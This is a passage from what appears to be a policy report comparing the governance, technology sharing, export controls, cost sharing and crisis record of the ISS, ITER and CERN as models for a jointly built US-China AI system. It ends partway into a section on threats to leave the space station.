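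In November 2022 ITER announced serious faults in the thermal shield and the vessel sectors. Pipes that carry cold helium through the shield had cracked because chlorine left over from the preparation for silver-coating had corroded the metal near the welds. Workers would have to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe. The sector edges that were to be welded together departed from the design by more than the automatic welding tools could handle, and the French nuclear regulator had already withheld permission to start welding. ITER had lowered one complete assembly of sector, shield and coils into the reactor pit in May 2022, and its crews lifted it out again in July 2023. They repaired the edges by adding metal in some places and machining it away in others.

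The sectors then on site were all Korean, so the mistakes don't show that parts from different countries did not fit together. A purely national project could have made the same ones. The division of work probably did more harm by weakening central control. The members' own agencies held most of the contracts for the components that ITER's central team had to assemble, so the team could not deal with a factory as an ordinary customer would. ITER had reformed its management in 2015 partly for this reason.

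When ITER's members signed the treaty in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. A 2016 plan moved that date to 2025. The current schedule, announced in July 2024, has ITER starting in 2034 and adds roughly €5 billion to the cost. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total cost at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure at the time, but ITER disputed the calculation.

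The move in ITER's start date from 2025 to 2034 somewhat exaggerates the latest delay, because the old plan started with a brief demonstration in an unfinished machine and the new one starts with real research in a more complete one. ITER now expects to run its magnets at full energy in 2036 instead of 2033, and to start using the fuel a fusion power plant would use in 2039 instead of 2035. Its managers blamed the pandemic and the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind components, as well as the repairs. Nobody can say how much time a single builder would have saved.

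It is also hard to measure whether the members learned what they had hoped to. China may have, since the institute in Hefei that made one of ITER's large ring-shaped magnets, under an agreement with Europe, is now helping to build a Chinese fusion machine called BEST nearby. But the institute was already running an advanced tokamak in 2006, so it would have known a good deal without ITER. ITER's members agreed from the start that everyone should learn about fusion, whereas a US government would probably see the prospect of China learning from a joint AI project as a reason not to take part.

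### A central laboratory with outside detectors

CERN also buys the same component from several factories, but it alone is in charge of the work. The Large Hadron Collider needed 1,232 main magnets, each 15 metres long, to bend the beams around its ring. CERN designed them and ordered them from three companies, in France, Germany and Italy. It bought the superconducting cable itself, supplied it to all three, and tested every magnet before installing it. The companies learned to wind and assemble the magnets, while knowledge of how the whole accelerator worked stayed mostly at CERN.

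Some countries outside CERN contributed accelerator parts. Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, built magnets that squeeze the beams just before they collide. In March 2007 the supports inside one of them broke during a pressure test in the tunnel, because the designers had overlooked an uneven force along its length, an error that several reviews had also missed. Central control did not prevent faults either. In September 2008, nine days after the first beam went round, a bad electrical connection between two magnets failed in a part of the machine for which CERN was responsible, releasing tonnes of helium. The accelerator did not run again until November 2009.

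In 2001 CERN told its members that the collider would cost several hundred million Swiss francs more than planned. To cover the increase, it cut other research and borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank. Because CERN had its own budget, it could do this without first settling which country's factory was at fault. The project still took less than 14 years from approval in 1994 to first beam, partly because CERN had already dug the tunnel for an earlier accelerator.

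The detectors, which record what comes out of the collisions, are built under a looser arrangement. Groups of universities and laboratories design them together, and their funding agencies promise particular parts in memoranda that are not legally binding. CMS, one of the two largest detectors, contains about 76,000 crystals that measure the energy of electrons and light. Factories in Russia and China grew the crystals over about ten years, and American institutes also had a large share in the collaboration. CMS is probably the closest CERN comes to a machine built by rivals, although the governments involved were only paying for parts of it.

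An institute that fails to deliver can delay its own detector, and its colleagues cannot take it to court. They rely on its reputation and on other members' willingness to help. The damage is limited because the accelerator can run without any one detector. The CMS teams also kept a delay in one place from stopping work everywhere else. They assembled their detector in 15 large sections at ground level while workers were still preparing the cavern, then lowered the sections about 100 metres underground.

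CERN's method would be hard for two rivals to adopt, because it depends on a laboratory that all the paying members trust to spend their money and keep the central design. Neither rival would easily trust such a laboratory on the other's soil. The table compares the advantages and drawbacks of the three methods.

| Method | Dependence | Learning | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate modules (ISS) | High in both directions. A late critical module can stop the project, and its maker gains bargaining power. | Limited. Each partner mainly learns its own module and the boundary with the next one. | Fast when a partner has modules ready, slow when its funding fails. | Backups, waivers for different standards, and a heavy burden of joint testing and operation. |
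| Same component from several members (ITER) | Lower for shared components, because one member can take over from another. All still wait for the complete set. | High. Several members gain experience with the same technology. | Slow. First experiments are due 28 years after the treaty. | Duplicate factories, weaker central control, and repairs during assembly. |
| Central laboratory with outside detectors (CERN) | High on the laboratory, low on any one institute. | Broad for detectors, but concentrated at the laboratory for the accelerator. | Fairly fast. The LHC took under 14 years, using an existing tunnel. | Large cash payments, and trust in whoever runs the laboratory. |

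## What partners were allowed to learn from one another

Under the ISS and ITER agreements, partners share what crosses the interface between their parts and what the others need to run the machine safely, but they may withhold most of the internal details of their own parts. A partner that attaches a module to a space station, for example, has to tell the others how heavy it is, how much power it draws and how its hatch locks, but not how to build another one. The Apollo-Soyuz engineers had treated their docking gear the same way. CERN had less to protect because it publishes its results, but Western governments still restricted the equipment that its Soviet partners could buy.

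### Data on the space station

Article 19 of the space station's Intergovernmental Agreement (text published by the Government of Canada) requires each partner's space agency to transfer the technical data and goods needed for its own share of the work. The duty has two large gaps. Both sides must agree that a transfer is necessary, so an agency can refuse a request by disputing the need. And no partner has to make a transfer that would break its own laws, including its export controls.

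Agencies normally share data for interfaces, safety and integration (making the parts work as one system) without restriction. If these purposes call for detailed design or manufacturing data, or related software, the agency must still supply it, subject to the same two gaps, but may mark it as export-controlled or a commercial secret. The receiving agency may then use it only for its own duties on the station and show it only to its contractors and subcontractors. Any other use or disclosure requires written permission from the state that sent it. Agencies transfer classified material only if both sides agree, and the recipient must guard it at least as closely as the sender does.

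An American company writing steering software, for example, might need to know how fast a valve in a Russian thruster closes. Russia would normally supply that figure without conditions. If the programmers also needed the valve's detailed design, Russia could mark the drawings to restrict their use. NASA could then give them to the company for that job, but the company could not use them to improve its own valves.

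Russia would struggle to find out if the company did so anyway. Each state must take reasonable steps to prevent misuse, such as writing the limits into its contracts, but Article 19 does not provide for inspections. Canada went further in its domestic law and made it illegal to knowingly pass on confidential station data without the provider's written consent, with exceptions for matters such as public safety. The duty to protect data also continues after a partner withdraws, which is useful in principle, but engineers will still remember the designs they have seen.

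Many people can be allowed to see a single document. Anything an agency sends to the European Space Agency (ESA) counts as sent to all the European partner states and to ESA's station contractors, unless the agency says otherwise when sending it.

Article 19 is much weaker on exchanges between companies, which do most of the detailed engineering. Governments promised only to encourage these exchanges and to make their best efforts to handle requests quickly, and national law governs the rest.

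The deference to national law probably owes something to how the United States approved the agreement. Ferrazzani and Farand, both from ESA, explain in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* that the US government treated the IGA as an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American negotiators therefore had to keep the text within existing US law. Ferrazzani and Farand regard the clauses on data and goods as a success and report that space agencies have reused them since 1988.

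### Inventions made in orbit

Patent law applies only within national borders, and no state owns the space that the International Space Station flies through. Article 21 of the station's Intergovernmental Agreement therefore treats each module, for intellectual property purposes, as the territory of the state that registered it. If a Canadian astronaut invents something in an American laboratory module, the invention legally took place in the United States, even if Canada helped with the experiment.

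Europe needed special rules because its partner states registered their hardware through ESA. Any of them may treat work in an ESA module as having happened on its own soil. To prevent repeated lawsuits, an owner whose patent covers several of these countries can recover damages in only one of them for the same infringement. Each country must also recognise a licence that is valid in any of the others. Article 21 also bars a company from suing for patent infringement merely because a rival's station component passed through its country on the way to a launch site.

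The clause on secret inventions matters most to rivals. Many governments have laws that let them hold back a patent application if the invention has military value. Under Article 21, a government may not use such a law to stop a foreigner who invented something aboard the station from filing in another partner state, as long as that state can also keep sensitive applications secret. The state that receives the first application may still classify it. The clause was an exception to the rule that the agreement should fit existing American law. Gantt notes in *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* that Congress had to pass legislation before the United States could comply with the 1988 version, and that the 1998 agreement kept the wording unchanged.

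### Licences for conversations

The US State Department controls the export of goods and data with military uses under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Explaining a controlled item to a foreign engineer counts as an export, even if both people are in Houston. Before a contractor's engineer could discuss such an item with counterparts at a Russian company, the contractor had to obtain a technical assistance agreement, a document approved by the State Department that lists the parties and what they may discuss. If a Russian colleague asked about something else, the engineer could not answer until the department approved a change.

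In 1998 Boeing, NASA's main station contractor, accepted a $10 million penalty over charges that it had given technical data to Russian and Ukrainian partners without approval. The charges concerned Sea Launch, a separate venture to launch satellites from a floating platform. One of the partners was Energia, the company behind much of Russia's part of the ISS.

*Lessons Learned and Recommendations on International Participation* (Jacobs and See, 2004) collects the experience of staff across the station programme. NASA initially believed it understood the export rules, but it and its partners kept running into unexpected obstacles. Contractors repeatedly found they could not discuss or transfer technical information because nobody had arranged a technical assistance agreement. Japan's space agency helped draft such agreements and eventually accepted them. In other cases, involving ESA, the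 two sides failed to agree, which caused numerous delays. Japan and most of the European partners were American allies, so this friction can't have come only from rivalry with Russia.

Commercial secrecy caused similar trouble. Some partners accepted the rules on proprietary data but did not get their contractors to agree to them. In other cases a partner cited a national law that NASA had not known about and that seemed to contradict what the partner had agreed to. Jacobs and See also write that the partners often argued about what data to exchange and that nobody enforced the agreements they reached.

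In at least one case, paying Russia worked better than barter, in which partners exchange goods or services without cash. Russia was supposed to supply models of its equipment for crew training under a barter, but never finished them under that arrangement. When NASA moved the models to a paid contract, Russia began work at once and delivered them.

Jacobs and See recommended that State Department officials join NASA's negotiating teams and that contractors plan for export approvals before they win the work. They also wanted fewer and simpler interfaces, because every connection between two partners' parts creates data that somebody has to clear for export. Their most restrictive proposal was that NASA should not offer a partner a part if secrecy might later prevent that partner from supplying the data NASA would need to certify it.

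### The ban on paying Russia

Congress restricted money as well as information. The *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* became law on 14 March of that year, four months before Russia launched Zvezda. It aimed to stop foreign companies, particularly Russian ones, from helping Iran acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Section 6 banned American payments to Russia in connection with the ISS unless the president determined that Russia was taking steps to prevent such help. The station's Russian builders could therefore lose American money because of what others in Russia sold to Iran.

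The ban became a serious problem after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, when the station came to depend on Russian craft. The Congressional Research Service (2005) warned that from April 2006 NASA would need to buy Russian services for its crews. According to the Sun Journal, NASA's head, Michael Griffin, saw the act as the chief obstacle to keeping Americans on the station continuously.

SpaceNews described several options. Congress could have let NASA buy seats on the Soyuz spacecraft, or buy the designs, materials and know-how to build it in the United States. Under the second option, the Americans would have learned how Russia's most valuable contribution worked internally, well beyond its interface. The government could also have argued that the act did not cover Energia, the company that built Soyuz, or kept the Shuttle flying longer.

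In 2005 Congress exempted Soyuz flights to the station from the ban, even though Russian behaviour had not met the act's aim. The Senate's text of the *Iran Nonproliferation Amendments Act of 2005* (U.S. Congress, 2005) cites an intelligence report that Russian entities were still supplying missile goods and know-how abroad in the second half of 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), Congress made the exemption because President Bush had announced in 2004 that the Shuttle would retire in 2010, after which only Soyuz could carry astronauts to the station.

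Congress extended the exemption in 2008, and in 2013 extended it again to the end of 2020. When it passed new sanctions against Russia in 2017, it exempted NASA's activities. Under the U.S. Code's *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, officials also may not treat that law as permission to impede Russian supplies to the agency. The United States could withhold payments as leverage over Russia only while it had another way to reach the station. Once it depended on Soyuz, enforcing the ban on payments would have hurt NASA at least as much as Russia.

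### What ITER's members brought and what they made

ITER's members wanted to learn from one another, so their agreement is more generous than the space station's IGA. Its annex on information and intellectual property, as attached to a US Department of Energy contract, separates "background" knowledge from "generated" knowledge. Background knowledge is what a member or its contractors had before the agreement took effect or developed outside it, while generated knowledge comes from work for ITER. Owners keep their background knowledge, and a member or company can also own what it generates for ITER. The others get licences to use the knowledge.

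| Knowledge | Use by ITER's central organisation | Other members, for public fusion research | Other members, for commercial fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a member or its contractor | Free licence | Free licence | Paid licence, on terms at least as good as outsiders get |
| Background that ITER needs, not confidential | Free licence | Free licence | Owner must try to offer a licence or the component on reasonable terms |
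| Background trade secrets that ITER needs | Free licence to build, run and repair ITER | Owner must try to sell a licence or the finished item | Owner must try to offer a licence or the component on reasonable terms |

Suppose a Japanese company already had a secret method for winding magnet coils before it worked on ITER. If ITER's engineers need the method to repair a coil, they can have it, but they must keep it confidential. Korea cannot demand the method, and Japan need only make its best efforts to sell Korean researchers either a licence or finished coils, which would keep the method secret. If the company then develops a better weld while working for ITER, Korea can use it in public fusion research without paying, and a Korean company can use it to build fusion power plants for a fee. Nobody is entitled to use the weld outside fusion, in medical scanners for example, although the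 annex encourages deals that would allow this.

Companies have an incentive to classify as much knowledge as they can as background, meaning knowledge they held before the contract, because they have fewer obligations to the other members for it. Background is also hard to separate from new knowledge when a contractor improves a process it already had. The ITER Organization's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024) therefore requires each bidder for a contract to list the relevant knowledge it already holds, and to sign the form even if it has none. The form becomes part of the contract and determines who gets access to which knowledge. One version of the model contract used by Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for ITER, requires a supplier to report any new knowledge without delay and gives the agency joint ownership of it.

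ITER members can ask for a licence only to technology they know exists. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a shared database in which contractors and the members' agencies declare the intellectual property they have brought to the project or produced in it. Specialists from every member have met each year since 2009 to deal with problems. ITER expected the number of records to grow, but that number would not measure how much one country's factories had learned from another's.

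ITER's free licences remove the risk of a lawsuit but don't supply the drawings, and a member can still refuse to send technology if its export laws forbid it. A country that leaves ITER keeps the licences it has already received, whereas a departing ISS partner must still protect the others' data but gains no lasting right to use it.

### Open results and restricted equipment at CERN

CERN's founders avoided most of these complications by staying away from secret work. Under Article II of its convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. These rules helped make a shared laboratory acceptable in the 1950s, when most governments associated nuclear physics with bombs. They also let Soviet physicists read CERN's findings at the same time as everyone else.

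The rule covers scientific results but not the magnets, electronics and computers that physicists also need. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exporting such goods through a committee called Cocom. A company in one member country could not sell a listed item to the Soviet Union unless the other members agreed to an exception. Switzerland, CERN's host, was not a member, but most of the states that owned the laboratory were, so their companies needed permission to export sensitive equipment.

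CERN was able to supply its beam equipment to the Soviet accelerator near Serpukhov, but computers were harder to supply. Around 1970 the British company ICL wanted to sell the institute there two large computers for analysing particle collisions. The American government held up the sale because it worried that such powerful computers could also help to design weapons. It allowed the sale in 1971 on condition that Western staff could check what the computers were doing. Unlike with a closed box, the Soviet institute got the whole machine, and the West tried to limit its use.

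### Leaks and delays

It is hard to find out whether the space station gave Russia's military anything useful. The specialists whom Logsdon and Millar consulted in 2000 saw a risk that engineers might continue weapons work alongside civilian projects, and do it better because of what they had learned from the Americans. One thought it would be very difficult to judge how far this had happened, or whether employees were selling their expertise privately. Another said that Russia had almost no purely military satellites left, since the armed forces and the civilian agency shared them. If so, the Americans could hardly have helped Russia's civilian space programme without also helping its military one.

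Some specialists doubted that Russia's military benefit from the ISS mattered much at the time. Russia's system for detecting a missile attack was falling apart, and a mistaken warning could have led to a launch against the United States. One specialist argued that a little military benefit might therefore make both countries safer, but accepted that it could become a more serious problem later. American companies were also supposed to gain access to Russian space technology, which was one reason the first Bush administration wanted closer ties.

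The best-known case of American space companies helping a rival too much involved China and was unrelated to the ISS. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed seconds after launch. Insurers wanted an outside review of China's explanation before they would cover more flights. Loral's engineers led the review and sent their findings to the Chinese without a licence. American officials feared that the advice on finding faults would help China make more reliable missiles, which have much in common with rockets. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002. How much China gained is still disputed, but the case helps to explain why export rules for space hardware were so strict while the partners were assembling the station.

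The evidence that controls slowed the station is better, though it also has gaps. Jacobs and See call export restrictions potentially "a huge Program overhead" and describe repeated delays, but give no figure in dollars or months. They also drew on people who experienced the delays but would seldom have heard about a leak that the rules prevented. Ferrazzani and Farand are much more positive, writing that the station's legal framework produced orderly decisions "without a trace of dispute". Both accounts may be right. A partner does not break Article 19 by withholding data that its export law forbids it to send, so engineers can wait for months without any formal dispute.

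Sharing only information about the interface works best while each part performs as its maker promised. NASA needed to know about Zvezda's walls and shields, not just the shape of its docking port, to calculate the risk of debris piercing the module. When a part fails, the other partners may need to know still more, as the insurers did after the Chinese crash. A jointly built AI would raise the same difficulty if its makers could not show that it was safe without revealing the parts they wanted to keep secret.

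ITER has a partial answer, because its central organisation can see things that the members cannot. If a regulator requires it for safety or quality control, a member must ensure that the organisation can use the trade secrets behind a component. The organisation must keep those secrets from everyone else to the extent agreed, and pay compensation for damage if it misuses them. The United States and Russia have no such body on the ISS, and sensitive data goes directly from one national agency to the other. Two rivals who wanted to copy ITER would need an organisation that both trusted with their secrets, and they would have to decide where to recruit its staff.

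## Who decides and who pays

The United States leads the space station partnership, but it cannot order Russia to do anything with a Russian module. ITER has no leading member, and all seven must agree on the most important questions. At CERN, a majority of the members can usually bind the rest. In all three projects, control of money or hardware has sometimes mattered more than the formal rules.

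### NASA's casting vote

Article 7 of the space station's Intergovernmental Agreement makes consensus the goal and leaves the procedure for resolving deadlocks to the memoranda between NASA and the other agencies. NASA and the Russian Space Agency's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998) provides for a Multilateral Coordination Board to oversee the station's operation. All five agencies have a seat, and NASA chairs the board. If the board cannot agree in the time available, the chairman may decide. The memorandum between NASA and the Government of Japan (1998) contains the same rule.

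The casting vote has two limits. The chairman cannot use it on mainly political questions, which the partners can settle only by consultation. And a partner that objects to a decision can take the dispute up to the heads of the agencies, and in the meantime need not carry out the decision on its own modules. NASA's vote is therefore weakest where the station depends on Russian hardware. For example, if NASA wants the station in a higher orbit and Russia thinks the move would waste fuel, NASA can decide in favour, but Russia can decline to fire the thrusters on Zvezda while the two sides talk.

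During the design and construction of the International Space Station, NASA chaired the board that controlled the station's layout and order of assembly. Russia could appeal the chairman's decisions to a committee with one American and one Russian co-chairman, who had to decide together and had no way to break a tie. During an appeal, NASA could go ahead with its own parts and Russia could leave its parts as they were.

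The International Space Station has different rules for emergencies because a deadlock could kill the crew. The agencies agree in advance on procedures for the emergencies they can foresee. In any other emergency, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and the people on it if the agencies disagree or cannot consult in time. In orbit, the whole crew works under one commander and follows one timetable.

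Cline and colleagues describe the United States as "first among equals" and write that NASA had hardly ever needed to decide alone. They worked for the agencies concerned and were writing in the station's first years. A casting vote can also affect decisions without being used, since partners who expect to lose have a reason to compromise.

In 2001 the United States postponed the living quarters and rescue craft it had promised because the station was over budget. This was the most important American decision of those years, and it did not need a vote. The partners had planned for a crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for everyone else. Without the American equipment the crew stayed at three, and NASA and Russia had equal shares of those places. Europe, Japan and Canada had the most to lose, and the partners outside the United States called the cuts unacceptable. But they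 had little legal ground to complain, because under the memorandum each agency's obligations depend on the money its government provides.

Russia also acted alone in 2001, when it sold a spare Soyuz seat to Dennis Tito, an American businessman. It could do so even though NASA chaired the partnership, because only Russia had a spacecraft with a seat for sale. NASA objected that a tourist would be a burden on a half-built station. When Tito and his two Russian crewmates arrived in Houston for training, NASA refused to train him, and the cosmonauts refused to train without him. He flew in April, after the partners had agreed on draft criteria for such visitors, and they published general rules the following January.

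### Jurisdiction over the modules

Russia's right to hold back on its own modules fits the station's legal structure. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999) explains that the negotiators could treat the station as one space object with many components or as separate objects joined together. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it, so a single registration would have put the whole station under one government. The partners chose separate registrations, so American law applies in the American laboratory and Russian law in Zvezda.

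The country that builds a module is not always the one that registers it. Russia built Zarya, but it counts as an American element, and so would a module for a large research centrifuge that Japan agreed to build. The European Space Agency is not a state and has no jurisdiction of its own, so, as Zhukov points out, eleven governments hold jurisdiction over one European laboratory.

Astronauts also stay under the jurisdiction of their own country anywhere on the station. If a Russian injured an American, Russia would have the first claim to prosecute. The United States could ask for consultations, and could then try the case itself if Russia agreed or failed to promise within 90 days to send the case to Russian prosecutors. Zhukov thought such a case was "rather far from reality".

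### The argument over "peaceful purposes"

The partners' hardest disagreement about how to use the space station was over military use, and it began among allies. The Outer Space Treaty refers to using space for "peaceful purposes" but does not define the phrase. The United States read it as a ban on aggression, which left room for military research. Canada, Europe and Japan wanted an agreement on a civil station for exclusively peaceful purposes, by which they meant one with no military sponsors.

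At first, the disagreement over what "peaceful purposes" meant seemed to have no practical importance. The US Defense Department had found during early planning that it did not need a crewed station, so NASA justified the project on civil and commercial grounds. Then, in December 1986, the Pentagon announced that it wanted to keep the option of doing research on board. This alarmed the allies, and the negotiations stalled. They resumed early in 1987, after Washington had assured its partners that the station would be used for peaceful purposes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space*. The assurance restarted the talks but did not resolve the disagreement over what the phrase meant.

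According to Cline and colleagues, the Defense Department insisted on a right to conduct national security work on the station's American modules "without the approval or review of other nations". The American negotiators knew that the department would not give way, even if the allies left the project, but the allies felt strongly enough to keep pressing. The governments had already argued elsewhere for years about the meaning of "peaceful purposes", and a common definition would have had consequences far beyond the station.

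The International Space Station partners agreed that each would judge what counts as peaceful use of the modules it supplies. The governments exchanged side letters on this when they signed the original agreement, and again in 1998 after Russia joined. In the second negotiation, Russia's view was close to that of the United States, its former enemy.

Article 9 of the 1998 space station agreement, in the text published by the Government of Canada, gives the partner that provides a module the right to decide whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Cline and colleagues describe much the same rule but say it appears only in the side letters. The letters may have added each government's own reading of what counts as peaceful.

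The rule matters in practice because the United States is entitled to nearly half the research space in the European and Japanese laboratories. If the Pentagon wanted to put an experiment in the Japanese laboratory, Japan could refuse, and NASA could not use its casting vote to overrule the refusal. But Japan could not stop the same experiment in an American module, and no partner can use the rule to deny others the station's shared resources, such as electricity. Canada probably got the least from the compromise. It supplied a robotic arm but no laboratory, so it had no space of its own to keep civilian, and it apparently could not withhold the arm from military work elsewhere on the station.

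Cline and colleagues call this "constructive ambiguity" and recommend it to future negotiators. It worked on the station because each experiment takes place in a module that has an owner. A jointly built AI could not be divided into American and Chinese parts in this way, because it would use the same weights to answer questions about troop movements and crop yields. The two governments would have to agree on which military questions the system may answer, or restrict access to it some other way.

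### Percentages, barter and "keep what you bring"

Each partner maintains its own modules and covers part of the common running costs, such as mission control and launching crews and food. NASA, Japan, Europe and Canada divide their portion of those common costs by fixed percentages, with NASA covering 76.6 percent, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3 and Canada 2.3. Each receives the same percentage of the electricity and crew time available for research in the four partners' part of the station.

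The space station partners divide laboratory space by a separate formula. Europe and Japan each keep 51 percent of their own laboratory and give 46.7 percent to NASA and 2.3 percent to Canada in return for power, cooling and other services. Canada earns its share by supplying the station's robotic arm.

Russia is outside both formulas. It keeps all of its research space and nearly all the resources its modules produce, and it covers its share of the common costs by doing work for the station. The negotiators called this principle "keep what you bring". They adopted it after failing to fit Russia into the percentages. Russia's economy was only just emerging from central planning, so nobody could agree on what a Russian service was worth in dollars, and its government could hardly have paid a bill anyway. The exception saved the negotiators from having to price everything, but every service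 exchanged between Russia and the other partners needed its own deal.

The other partners also avoided sending money abroad when they could, because legislatures prefer to spend at home. In exchange for the Shuttle carrying its Columbus laboratory into orbit, Europe had its own companies build two connecting modules for NASA. Japan offered NASA the centrifuge module, other research equipment and a launch on a Japanese rocket in return for the launch of its own laboratory. The partners considered a barter fair if both sides accepted it, and did not try to match the dollar values. NASA later cancelled the centrifuge module, after Japan had done much of the work on it.

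The penalty for failing to pay is mild. If an agency does not cover its share, the others discuss what to do and may reduce its rights to use the station. The United States and China could use barter in an AI project, with one side supplying chips and the other data or engineers. Like the station's negotiators, they would have to value things that have no common market price, and they would probably be less willing than allies to accept a rough bargain.

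### ITER's Council and its seven agencies

In December 2003, before ITER had a treaty, the six governments then involved met to choose a site and split evenly. China and Russia supported Europe's candidate in France, while the United States and Korea supported Japan's at Rokkasho. Nobody had the authority to break the tie. It lasted until June 2005, when Japan gave up the reactor in return for a fifth of the staff posts, the right to nominate the first Director-General, some of Europe's manufacturing work and European money for fusion research in Japan.

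The 2006 ITER treaty kept the requirement that members agree on large questions. The Council, which represents the members, must be unanimous to appoint the Director-General, set the total budget for a phase of the project, change the members' shares or admit a new member. On most other questions, the members seek consensus and vote if they cannot reach it. Their votes are weighted by contribution, as they were earlier in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. If the weights followed construction shares, Europe would have about five times the weight of China or the United States, but less than half of the total.

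Europe pays that larger share because the host gets the building work and much of the local spending. Once ITER is running, Europe's share is due to fall to 34 percent of the operating costs, with the United States and Japan paying 13 percent each and the other four members 10 percent each.

During construction, the members contribute mostly finished parts, and ITER credits each part at a value fixed in advance, in a unit based on the January 1989 dollar. Korea gets the same credit for a section of the vessel whether it costs more or less than expected, so the members don't have to audit one another's factories. But fixed credits also gave members a reason to resist improvements to the design. If the central engineers asked for a change that made a part more expensive, the member supplying it could have to spend more for the same credit, and a technical question could become an argument between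 governments about money.

The Director-General had little power to settle such arguments. He is ITER's chief executive, appointed for five years with one possible extension. He directs the central staff in France and is responsible for the reactor's safety. But he could not give orders to the members' seven domestic agencies, which answer to their own governments.

The treaty requires an outside assessment of ITER's management every two years. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, was severe. It found that ITER lacked the habits of a construction project, with an unrealistic schedule, too many senior managers, slow decisions and weak engineering of the machine as a whole. It also found that the interests of the central organisation and the domestic agencies were not aligned. It made eleven recommendations, including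 the early replacement of the Director-General, Osamu Motojima.

Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, took over ITER in March 2015 with a mandate for reform. He set up a board where he and the heads of the seven agencies met regularly to settle problems. The members agreed to a reserve fund, so that he could approve a necessary design change without first negotiating over who would pay for it. Central and agency staff also began working in joint teams on some of the most troublesome parts.

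These reforms addressed the right problem, but they did not change the treaty, and the agencies still answer to their own governments. ITER later failed to start in 2025, but partly for other reasons, so the delay does not clearly show how well the reforms worked.

The central organisation also cannot compel a member to pay. For the 2008 budget year, the US government asked Congress to provide $160 million for ITER and received less than $11 million. The other members had to wait for a later Congress to provide more.

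### CERN's votes and its single laboratory

Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, however much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority. Approving the budget takes two-thirds of the members voting, and appointing a Director-General takes two-thirds of all members. Only a few decisions, such as admitting a new state, must be unanimous. A member that falls too far behind on its contributions can lose its vote, which is a clearer penalty than the space station has.

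Each CERN member's contribution is based on its net national income, averaged over recent years, so richer countries pay more for the same vote. Members pay in cash, and one laboratory, with one staff and one budget, is run by the Director-General, who can move engineers from one problem to another, or cancel an order with a company, without asking that company's government.

In practice, large contributors have more influence than their one vote gives them. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, but Germany and the United Kingdom held out. They provided about a third of CERN's income, so the others could hardly build the machine without them. They argued that France and Switzerland gained the most as hosts and should pay more. France and Switzerland offered extra contributions, and the Council approved the collider that December.

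France and Switzerland also have limited control over CERN, even though it is on their territory. Both have agreed that their officials may not enter its premises without the Director-General's consent. This is a useful model for a shared data centre, though the two governments have had little reason to break the agreement.

### Blocking and overriding

| | ISS | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | Consensus | Unanimity on the largest questions. Otherwise consensus, then weighted votes. | One vote per member, usually with a simple or two-thirds majority |
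| Chief executive | None. NASA manages the whole and each agency its own modules. | A Director-General, with seven domestic agencies outside his command | A Director-General who runs the whole laboratory |
| Who pays | Each partner for its own modules. Common costs by percentage, except for Russia. | Europe 45.6 percent, the others 9.1 percent each, mostly in finished parts | Members pay cash according to national income |
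| Deadlock | NASA decides technical questions. Political ones go to consultation. | No one can decide for the members where the treaty requires unanimity | The Council votes, but may wait for its largest contributors |
| Can one member block? | Yes, on its own modules and on political questions | Yes, on the largest questions | Rarely by its vote, sometimes with its money |
| Can a leader override? | Yes, on technical questions and in emergencies | No | There is no leading state, but a majority can override a minority |

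Of the three projects' decision rules, unanimity gave rivals the most power to block each other. Under ITER's rules, China and the United States can each veto the other's candidate for Director-General. Only the space station's rules let a leading state override the others, by giving the United States a casting vote. America's allies had accepted its leadership years before Russia joined. Russia accepted it when it was short of money, and kept control of essential modules.

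Neither the United States nor China would be likely to give the other a casting vote over a shared AI system. Majority voting would not help, since two members with equal votes either agree or tie. They could add other countries to break ties, but each would then worry that those countries favored its rival. The remaining option is to require something close to ITER's unanimity for changes to the weights or the rules of use, and to accept the delays that unanimity brings.

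Unanimity would be dangerous in an emergency. If the system began to give false warnings of an attack, one government might want to switch it off while the other still trusted it. The space station's partners dealt with a similar danger by writing procedures in advance and letting NASA act when no procedure applied. Two rivals could also write procedures in advance, for example by agreeing on faults that would shut the system down automatically. For an unforeseen fault, they would have to either let one side stop the system alone, which would make the system less neutral, or leave it running until both agreed.

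## What happened when political relations broke down

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Both times it was a partner in the ISS, a member of ITER and an Observer at CERN, and most of the governments it worked with there imposed sanctions on it. Because all three projects faced the same crises at the same time, their records are easier to compare. After 2014 they carried on much as before. After 2022 the station's partners kept flying together and ITER kept Russia as a full member, but CERN ended its cooperation with Russian institutes.

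### After Crimea

In April 2014 NASA suspended most of its contact with the Russian government but exempted the space station. It had little choice, because only Russia's Soyuz could carry astronauts to the station at the time. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for the space industry, was under American sanctions, and he suggested that NASA send its astronauts up with a trampoline. In May he said that Russia would leave the station after 2020 and stop selling rocket engines for American military launches. But Russia kept supplying the engines, and in 2015 it agreed to stay on the station until 2024.

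On 31 July 2014, EU member governments also adopted the bloc's main restrictions on trade with Russia, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014). ITER's members went on building the reactor while the regulation was in force. CERN even signed a new cooperation agreement with Russia in 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea, to follow one from 1993, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*.

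### Threats to leave the space station

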